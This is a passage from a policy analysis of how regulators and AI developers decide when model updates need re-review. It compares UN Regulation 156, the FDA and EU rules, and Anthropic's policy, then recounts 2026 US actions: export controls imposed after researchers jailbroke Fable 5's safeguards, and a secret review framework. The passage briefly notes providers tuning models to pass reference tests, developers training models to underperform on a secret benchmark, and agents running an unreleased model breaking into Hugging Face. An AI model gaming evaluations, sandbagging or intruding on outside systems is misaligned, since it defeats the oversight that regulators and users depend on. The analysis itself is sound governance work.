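Vehicle regulators link a software identifier to the approval. UN Regulation 156, in force since 2021, provides for a software identification number called an RXSWIN, which covers the software relevant to one vehicle regulation. The X stands for the regulation's number, so software relevant to steering, covered by Regulation 79, has an R79SWIN. Before an update, the manufacturer must assess whether it affects anything the authority has approved. If the update requires an extended or new approval, the RXSWIN changes too. An inspector can read it through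 the vehicle's diagnostic port.

Unlike a hash, this number can stay the same through updates that don't affect the approval. The manufacturer must record the exact software versions each number covers. An AI provider could do something similar by publishing one identifier for everything relevant to its cyber safeguards, including the weights, filters, system prompt and routing.

The weakness is that the manufacturer is the first to judge whether an update is relevant. If it wrongly decides that one is not, the number stays the same and an inspector sees nothing unusual. Authorities reduce this risk by auditing the manufacturer's process for managing updates, and the resulting certificate lasts at most three years.

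The method would also be less precise for AI. Engineers can often identify which software controls a car's steering, but a language model uses the same weights for programming, biology and everything else. Almost any retraining could therefore affect every approved characteristic, and all the numbers would have to change together.

### Anthropic's move from fixed intervals to judgement

Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic compared its models with the last one that had gone through a comprehensive assessment. A model needed a new assessment if its improvement on tests in risky areas was equivalent to at least a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more computing power. It also needed one after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements, which Anthropic tracked by calendar time because it had no good way to measure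 their effect. The Responsible Scaling Officer could also order an assessment at any time.

If effective compute grew ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's example, a fourfold increase would take about seven and a half months, so the six-month limit would usually have come first.

The interval was originally three months. Anthropic reported in October 2024 that it had missed this deadline by three days while its teams improved their methods. It extended the interval because the shorter one had made teams prioritize frequent testing over more thorough testing. This is a company's account of its own rule, but it is direct evidence that reviewing models more often can make the reviews worse.

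Version 3 of Anthropic's policy replaced the fixed triggers for individual models with a judgement. When the company releases a model it considers "significantly more capable" than earlier ones, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks. The policy gives no number for "significantly". A judgement can take account of abilities that a single measure misses, and effective compute was hard to measure. But if the company doesn't publish an analysis, an outsider can't easily show that it should have.

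The comparison has also changed. In version 3.0, Anthropic compared a new model with those in its latest Risk Report. In version 3.4, it compares a new model with every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public, including in a system card, the safety document that accompanies a release. A series of modest improvements, each with its own system card, might therefore never produce a model "significantly more capable" than the last. Anthropic also says it aims to make its Risk Reports more thorough than its system cards, so the comparison may rest on less thorough analysis.

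The regular Risk Reports limit this problem because each must cover all of Anthropic's publicly deployed models. Anthropic must also report noteworthy departures from the safeguards it has described, but it will generally do so in the next Risk Report, which could be months after a filter is weakened.

| Rule | What counts as a large change | Who judges first | What can escape |
|---|---|---|---|
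| EU, high-risk systems | An unplanned change that affects compliance or purpose | Provider | Planned changes that harm other systems, and perhaps gradual drift |
| EU, general-purpose models | More than a third of the original training compute | Company modifying another's model | Prompts, filters, most fine-tuning, and the original provider's own changes |
| FDA change plan | A change outside the plan or below its test standards | Manufacturer, under a plan the FDA authorised | Faults the agreed tests don't measure |
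| UN Regulation 156 | An effect on an approved vehicle characteristic | Manufacturer, with an audited process | Updates wrongly judged irrelevant |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Four times the effective compute, or six months of improvements | Anthropic | Smaller gains between assessments |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | A "significantly more capable" model | Anthropic | Series of small gains, until the next Risk Report |

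In every row, the company that makes the change is also the first to judge how important it is. The company usually knows the most about the change, but it also has a reason to avoid the cost of another review.

### Three triggers with different duties

Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing vague terms such as "material change" with three triggers, each with its own duty:

- A capability trigger applies when a model's results on a set of benchmarks shift by more than a fixed amount, when it gains a dangerous ability, or when its refusals change significantly on a fixed set of safety tests. The duty is a full re-evaluation.
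- A drift trigger applies when the model's answers to a large set of prompts move further than a chosen limit from its earlier answers. The duty is to update the documentation.
- A component trigger applies when the provider changes something around the model, such as its system prompt, filters, tools, routing or computing budget for each answer. The duty is to log and disclose the change within a fixed period.

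The component trigger would have helped the invented agency whose provider loosened a filter in April, because the provider would have had to disclose the change. But a component change by itself requires only disclosure, so somebody would still have had to run a new round of safety tests, which could then have set off a full re-evaluation.

Matching the duty to the change is sensible, because a provider may edit prompts and filters too often for a full evaluation each time. Choosing the numbers is the difficult part. Abraham and Bucknall leave open which behaviours should count and how much they may change. They also warn that providers could tune a model to do well on the reference tests while it drifts in other ways. Changing the tests regularly and giving trusted outsiders some secret ones would make this harder, though not impossible.

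The proposal works best for hosted models, where one provider controls the updates. Anyone can modify an open-weight model, and there may be no single company to hold responsible for disclosure.

### Tests by the organisation using the model

An organisation can also test updates itself, without waiting for the provider to disclose them. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes a three-part procedure. The organisation first writes down how the model must behave in its own application. It then groups its tests by the kind of failure it worries about and scores each group separately. Finally, a gate compares each score with the required level and sends the update for review if any score falls short.

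In one example, a company uses a model to write software. Code that works with a database must pass more than 95% of its tests, machine-readable output must always be valid, and the security tests must find no violations. Scoring each group of tests separately prevents an improvement in one group from hiding a failure in another.

Chishti and colleagues tested the approach on seven Claude models, running each of 25 prompts three to five times. Code for logging users in and working with databases was fairly stable across models, while structured output varied more. For instance, one model wrapped its answers in extra data, and another wrote JavaScript instead of Python. Any of these differences might break a program that depends on the output, and an average score could have hidden them.

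The trial is weaker evidence about silent updates. A database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, which Chishti and colleagues took as a sign of a hidden infrastructure change. But identical prompts sometimes passed in one run and failed in another, so chance is also plausible. The researchers used Claude's website, where they couldn't fix the exact version or settings.

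They acknowledge that they chose their required levels by intuition. A strict level can cause many false alarms. If a model gives valid answers 99% of the time and the gate requires 100 valid answers out of 100, the model will fail the gate about 63% of the time. The organisation could allow a few failures, but only if its software can handle them safely.

An approval gate can hold back an update only if the organisation can keep using the old version. If the organisation calls the model through an alias, the new version may already be live when the tests run, and the organisation would have to switch to a fallback if it failed. The organisation's tests measure how well the model does the organisation's work, but not how much it could help an attacker with the safeguards off. Evidence of that still has to come from the provider or an evaluator with special access.

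### Small changes that add up

Any numerical trigger also needs a baseline. Suppose an agency approves a model with a safety score of 95 and requires a review if the score falls by 5 points or more. The provider then releases four updates, each of which lowers the score by 3. If the agency compares each update with the previous version, none of them triggers a review, even though the score ends up at 83. Comparing them with the approved version would trigger a review at the second update, when the score reaches 89.

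| Version | Safety score | Fall from previous version | Fall from approved version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 95 | | |
| Update 1 | 92 | 3 | 3 |
| Update 2 | 89 | 3 | 6 |
| Update 3 | 86 | 3 | 9 |
| Update 4 | 83 | 3 | 12 |

Compared with the previous version, no update triggers a review, although the score falls by 12 points altogether. Compared with the approved version, the second update does. With *s*₀ for the approved version's score and *s*ₙ for the score after *n* updates, the better rule is:

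> Review the system if *s*₀ − *s*ₙ ≥ 5.

The baseline should move only after a proper review. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, for example, compared each model with the last one that had been through a comprehensive assessment. The EU's definition of substantial modification similarly refers to the first conformity assessment.

Even this rule permits a slow decline if reviewers keep accepting small losses. If they approve the second update at 89 and use it as the new baseline, the fourth update triggers the next review at 83, and they may accept that too. The agency can prevent this by also refusing to approve any version below a fixed minimum, such as 90.

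Measurement error makes the trigger less reliable than it appears in the table. If the agency scores each version on a different random set of 400 requests, the measured fall at the second update will reach 5 points only about 70% of the time. By the third update, the chance rises to more than 97%. Using the same requests each time would usually reduce the error, but it would also make it easier for a provider to tune its model to the test.

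A trigger for re-approval works only if somebody notices the change. An expiry date covers changes that nobody reports, because the review takes place anyway. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) argues that approvals under the AI Act should have an expiry date and a stated level of confidence. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required a review of its stronger safeguards at least once a year.

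### Security fixes that cannot wait

*Conformance as a Distribution* also proposes treating any change to a system's recorded configuration as a substantial modification. This would catch small edits that other rules miss, but requiring a new approval before every change would also delay repairs. When someone finds a jailbreak, the provider may need to retrain a filter or change the system prompt within hours. Anthropic's plans for its safeguards include regular filter updates and rapid patches for this reason.

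Whether a fix should wait depends on the harm from the known flaw and the risk that the fix is faulty. Let *a* be the number of harmful answers the flaw allows each day, *q* the chance that the fix is faulty, and *b* the number of harmful answers a faulty fix would allow each day. If the review takes the same time either way, and would find the fault, releasing the fix first does less expected harm when:

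> *q* × *b* < *a*

Suppose a jailbreak produces 50 harmful answers a day, one fix in 20 is faulty, and a faulty fix allows 200 a day. Releasing the fix immediately would lead to 10 harmful answers a day on average, compared with 50 if the developer waits for a review. Over a two-week review, the totals would be 140 and 700.

The same calculation usually favours reviewing a new model first. If the current model has no urgent flaw, *a* is close to zero, while a more capable model could do much more damage if its safeguards fail. The formula also gives all harmful answers equal weight, so it is a poor guide when a single failure could be catastrophic.

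The agency could avoid most of these delays by using the FDA's approach. It could approve filter updates in advance on condition that the weights stay the same, the new filter still stops at least 95 of 100 harmful test requests, and the provider reports the change within a day. The provider would also have to keep the old filter ready in case the new one failed. A retrained model would still need a full review before staff could use it.

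A provider might label ordinary changes as security fixes to get them approved faster. The agency could discourage this by making each emergency approval expire after, say, 30 days unless a reviewer has examined the change.

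## How the United States combined a threshold with named models in 2026

In June 2026 the US government had to decide whether a gap in one model's safeguards justified taking the model off the market, and it restricted two Anthropic models by name. Ten days earlier, President Donald Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which uses a capability threshold to select models for review, but officials had not yet set the threshold.

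### The threshold in Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June. It gave officials 60 days to build a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber abilities and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, consults other officials and then decides whether a model is covered.

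In the same 60 days, officials had to design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which the government helps to choose. A draft of the order allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware. Because the 30 days come before the first release to partners, the public may have to wait longer than 30 days.

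The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permit for new models. Its published text also sets no pass mark, lists no required safeguards, and does not specify what happens if reviewers find a serious danger. It therefore contains only part of a deployment gate, a threshold that determines which models the government asks to see.

The benchmark covers only cyber abilities, so a model that was weak at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points to other possible gaps. Major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risks. Federal systems that hold sensitive details about models could also become targets.

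### The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 controls

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. In the preceding weeks, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organisations had helped Anthropic attack Fable 5's safeguards, for thousands of hours in total. No tester found a universal jailbreak, which would unblock a wide range of harmful abilities.

Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 pm on 12 June. It barred the company from giving either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The ban covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Its other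 models stayed available.

Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company later explained that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws for the researchers and had written code showing how to exploit one of them.

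On 26 June, Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption also covered foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. Anthropic could then restore the model to a group of US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 remained unavailable, even though it had stronger safeguards than Mythos 5. Restoring Mythos 5 first makes sense if the government was judging the users as well as the model, since it could check a short list of organisations but not the general public.

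Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

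### The new filter and the dispute over severity

Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and in the rest the model may give information that is not detailed enough to help an attacker.

A 99% block rate would be less reassuring against someone who could keep trying. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, and Anthropic monitors use of the model to catch people who persist. The figure's main limitation is that it covers one known technique, so it doesn't measure how well the filter handles unreported ones.

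The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested the safeguards from before and after the change. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers found both sets "extraordinarily strong". If so, one part of the department thought highly of safeguards that had not kept the department from imposing export controls. The two views can be consistent, because even the best available safeguards can be too weak for a particular model.

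The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic did not say how many more, so outsiders can't weigh these errors against the benefit. If the classifier wrongly flagged one more coding session in every hundred, a service with a million coding sessions a day would send requests from 10,000 more sessions a day to the weaker Opus 4.8.

Anthropic fixed the gap but disputed that it was serious. The company sets its classifiers to block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and it argued that the technique had only got requests within this margin past them. To support this, it tested other models and found that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same software flaws, and that every model tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code for exploiting the one flaw. The company argued that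 recalling a model over such a narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government applied the same standard to everyone.

The comparison is good evidence that the demonstrated results were not dangerous in themselves, but weaker evidence about what else the technique might have unlocked. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, so a gap in its safeguards could expose far more capability than a similar gap in Haiku's. Anthropic says this technique exposed no such capability, but the company had a large commercial interest in that conclusion, and the government has not published its own assessment.

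Anthropic has since begun drafting a common severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak by how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. According to Anthropic, the Amazon technique would score low on added ability. If a developer and a government disagreed about a jailbreak's severity, they could use the separate scores to identify where they differed.

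### The restricted preview of GPT-5.6

Two White House offices asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of government-approved partners at first. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the preview began on 26 June with around 20 companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026). On 8 July the administration cleared the model for a broad launch.

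OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* put the strongest version of the model below "Critical", the highest cyber threshold in the company's *Preparedness Framework*. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and some of the building blocks of an exploit but did not produce a complete working attack by itself. But on another benchmark it was competitive with Anthropic's Mythos Preview while writing about a third as much text, so the government had some reason for caution. OpenAI agreed to the preview as a short-term step but objected to making such a process the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from cyber defenders and other users.

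By September, OpenAI had designated GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach its Critical threshold, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026). Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI first gave the model to a limited set of organisations, planned to add paying ChatGPT customers and developers within days, and kept the model's strongest cyber abilities for a small group of trusted testers. Because the government's threshold is classified, outsiders can't tell whether it is stricter or looser than OpenAI's.

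### What the government named and what it measured

| Date in 2026 | Action | What it named | Public evidence of measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Executive order | No model | Plans for a classified cyber benchmark |
| 12 June | Export controls | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | None in the letter |
| 26 June | Partial exemption | Mythos 5 and certain partners | None from the government |
| 26 June | Limited preview | GPT-5.6 and about 20 partners | OpenAI's own tests |
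| 30 June | End of export controls | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic's block rate and its account of CAISI's tests |

Nothing public shows that the government ran the same test on Fable 5, GPT-5.6 and their competitors before deciding which to restrict, though it may have measured much more than it disclosed. Four Members of Congress (2026), two from each party, asked Lutnick in a letter on 18 June whether the worrying ability was unique to one model, whether the department had evaluated all models against the same standard, and what criteria it would use to end the restriction.

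The names were also imprecise. Lutnick's statement of 30 June, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, ended the licence requirement for "the Mythos or Fable models". It did not mention a snapshot or a filter version, so the controls would not return automatically if Anthropic loosened Fable 5's new filter. The company's commitments reduce this risk, but they depend on Anthropic reporting the change.

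A 30-day review would not necessarily have prevented the shutdown either. Government testers had attacked Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but the government still learned something new from the Amazon report days afterwards. Pre-release testing can find some flaws, but a deployment gate also needs a procedure for handling flaws found after release.

### The framework completed in August

On 3 August a White House official announced that the framework was complete, on schedule. The official did not disclose its contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. At a meeting the next day, officials showed the final version to invited companies but did not let them scan or photograph it.

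Most of what the public knows comes from unnamed people at or near that meeting. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August, a covered model is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and presents national security risks, but the last two terms are not clearly defined. During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment with detailed records of who used it. Officials from several agencies would take part, and they want models that are nearly ready for release.

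"State of the art" is a relative standard. Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 hacking tasks in August, the best score in the world at the time, and another company's model solves 80 the following spring, when the best score is 95. Both could do the same damage, but a strictly relative definition would cover only the first. A fixed limit would cover both, though as models improved it would eventually cover almost every new release. The classified threshold may settle this, but companies without access to it can't plan for the result.

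The framework would also limit employees' access to a model during its review, and this limit seems to cover the developer's own staff (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). That would partly address the risk from using a model inside the company before release. Earlier that year, agents running an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Yet the framework has no process for companies to report such incidents publicly, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September.

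### The exemption for open models

The framework reportedly excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. It also states explicitly that nothing in it restricts these models after release. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026), in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, confirmed the exemption with three people familiar with the policy. Some companies that work with open weights told Nolan they were unsure whether they could submit a model anyway.

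There are practical reasons for leaving these models out. They did not yet match the best American closed models, and many of the strongest came from Chinese companies with little reason to volunteer for an American review. In *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026), Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said the framework was never going to be the right tool for Chinese models such as Kimi K3 or Qwen. The government could use purchasing rules or trade restrictions for those instead.

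However, a review before release matters more for an open model than for a closed one. Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5, change its filter and release it again, but a developer can't recall weights that people have already downloaded or stop them from removing the safeguards. The reported exemption would let an American open model skip the review even if it became as good at hacking as the best closed ones. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation, told Axios that the administration seemed more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly than of Chinese competition.

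The framework was still unpublished by mid-October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed its coverage and who could read it as unsettled. No official text appears to have followed by early December. The controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are no longer in force, but Commerce can reinstate them, and the public still has no threshold for judging whether it should.

### The case for secrecy and speed

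The White House did not respond when Semafor asked why it was keeping the framework private. One good argument for a secret benchmark is that a developer that knew the tasks could train a model to do badly on them without reducing its wider hacking ability. Some of the tasks might also contain unpublished software flaws or reveal what American agencies know about attacks.

These reasons apply much less to the procedures. Constantin (2026) writes in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified but the framework itself is not. Without revealing any test questions, the government could publish who reviews a model, how long they have, how a developer can contest the result, and what ends a restriction.

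Speed is easier to defend, because a few weeks of consultation could be far too long if a jailbreak did expose a powerful hacking tool to the public. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who leads the Commerce bureau in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the controls on Anthropic had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. Even the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a strongly critical article, concedes that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

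An emergency power like this is most useful when its scope matches the danger. The June letter took effect immediately, but because it covered every foreign national, it also cut off American users and the defenders who were using Mythos 5 to find and fix flaws. A quick but narrower decision, reviewed within days, might have reduced the risk with much less disruption.

### Legal certainty

The executive order cites no law that would let officials require a permit. According to Just Security, a mandatory scheme without such a law would quickly fail in court. Commerce therefore used a different power, which lets it tell a single company by letter that it needs an export licence for a particular item.

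Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department had not previously treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The letter also counted remote use of a model as an export, although the department had concluded in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over remote access.

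An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the controls. The government withdrew the controls on 30 June, which may have made a ruling less likely. Without a ruling, the next developer to receive such a letter will not know whether it is lawful.

Critics from different political camps have concluded that the scheme is voluntary in name only. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls it a de facto involuntary licensing regime. The Center for American Progress reasons that after Anthropic lost access to its newest products, OpenAI could hardly treat a request about GPT-5.6 as optional. This inference is plausible, but OpenAI said it cooperated because that was the quickest route to a full launch. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser, told Politico that the process was an "opaque, almost vibes-based system" (quoted in PYMNTS).

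Secrecy also makes favouritism harder to rule out. Anthropic was already fighting the Defense Department in court when Commerce restricted its models. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who grants early access to one political party and denies it to the other, or delays a model that competes with a company the president's family has invested in. It offers no evidence that either has happened. But without published criteria, even an official who acted fairly would struggle to prove it.

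### Whether the scheme favours large firms

Smaller developers have a different complaint. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that mostly large companies read the framework and that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. Nolan reports a fear that customers will prefer closed models that look "government-approved". Companies that officials did not brief may also avoid the review because they know too little about it.

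Reviews could also have the opposite effect on competition. Large developers bear the delays, and in June Anthropic and OpenAI could not sell their best models freely. Companies with less advanced systems will probably never face a review, which gives them a chance to catch up. Which effect is larger depends on whether buyers treat a review as a mark of quality, and it is too early to tell.

The choice of trusted partners may matter more. A bank or software company with early access to a powerful model can find flaws in its own systems weeks before its rivals can find flaws in theirs. The order contains no criteria for who qualifies.

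### Proposals for reform

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the models. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on money from AI developers. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. The National Institute of Standards and Technology would publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what each organisation does. Adding an assessor would make the process slower and more expensive, but the tests could stay secret.

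Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could use an existing category of the export rules to publish technical parameters for the models that concern it. Developers could then check their models against a general rule instead of waiting for a letter. Publishing exact limits would make them easier to evade, so this proposal conflicts with keeping the benchmark classified.

Others want Congress to act. The Center for American Progress would let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. It regards two recent bills, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts at legislation. The FRONTIER Act would put a civilian agency in charge of oversight. Anthropic also supports a government power to block unsafe deployments if it comes from a transparent statutory process and applies equally to all frontier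 developers.

### How a combined gate would run

These proposals could fit into a single gate that uses a threshold to choose which models need a review and a list to record what the reviewers approved. Write *w* for a snapshot's weights, *g* for its safeguards and *u* for the people allowed to use it. Let *s*(*w*) be its score with the safeguards off, *τ* the limit, *m* the safety margin and *L* the list of approvals currently in force. The rule is:

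> Permit (*w*, *g*, *u*) if and only if *s*(*w*) < *τ* − *m*, or (*w*, *g*, *u*) is in *L*.

Suppose an authority has a secret test of 100 hacking tasks, a limit of 60 and a margin of 10. A model that solves 45 can go on sale without further review. Another solves 72, so its developer submits it along with two planned products. The public product has a filter, and the other, for 40 named hospitals and utilities, doesn't. After testing the filter and checking the 40 organisations, the authority adds two entries to its list:

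| | Public product | Defenders' product |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Snapshot A | Snapshot A |
| Safeguards | Filter version 7 | No cyber filter, but full records of use |
| Permitted users | Anyone | The 40 named organisations |
| Expires after | 12 months | 6 months |
| What ends approval early | New weights, a weaker filter or a severe jailbreak | New weights, or access by anyone not on the list |

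Under a gate like this in June 2026, independent testers would have scored the Amazon technique on a published severity scale. If they had agreed with Anthropic that it was minor, Fable 5 could have stayed on sale while the company fixed the filter by a deadline. If they had found it severe, the re-approval trigger would have suspended only Fable 5. Mythos 5's partners could have kept working, because a way around Fable 5's safeguards gave them little they didn't already have. Fable 5 would then have returned under a new entry that named the new filter. The authority would also have had scores for GPT-5.6 and other models on the same test, which would have answered one of the main questions from Congress.

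Most of the work would come after the first approval. If developers released 100 models a year and eight exceeded the limit, the authority would review eight models. If each model came as two products whose safeguards changed six times a year, the authority would also have to check 96 changes. It would need to approve routine filter improvements in advance, as the FDA does with its change plans, or the list would soon be out of date.

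It would also need a rule for models that nobody has tested. The rule could require the test for any model trained with more than a set amount of compute, much as California's law uses compute to decide which developers need a safety policy. The authority would also need the power to call in a model that scored 45 for review if later evidence showed it was much better at hacking than its score suggested.

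Only part of this gate would work for open-weight models. The authority could test the weights before release and record their hash, but it could not control who used them or keep a filter in place, so it would have to judge the model as if it had no safeguards. It also could not recall the copies if it later reversed its decision.
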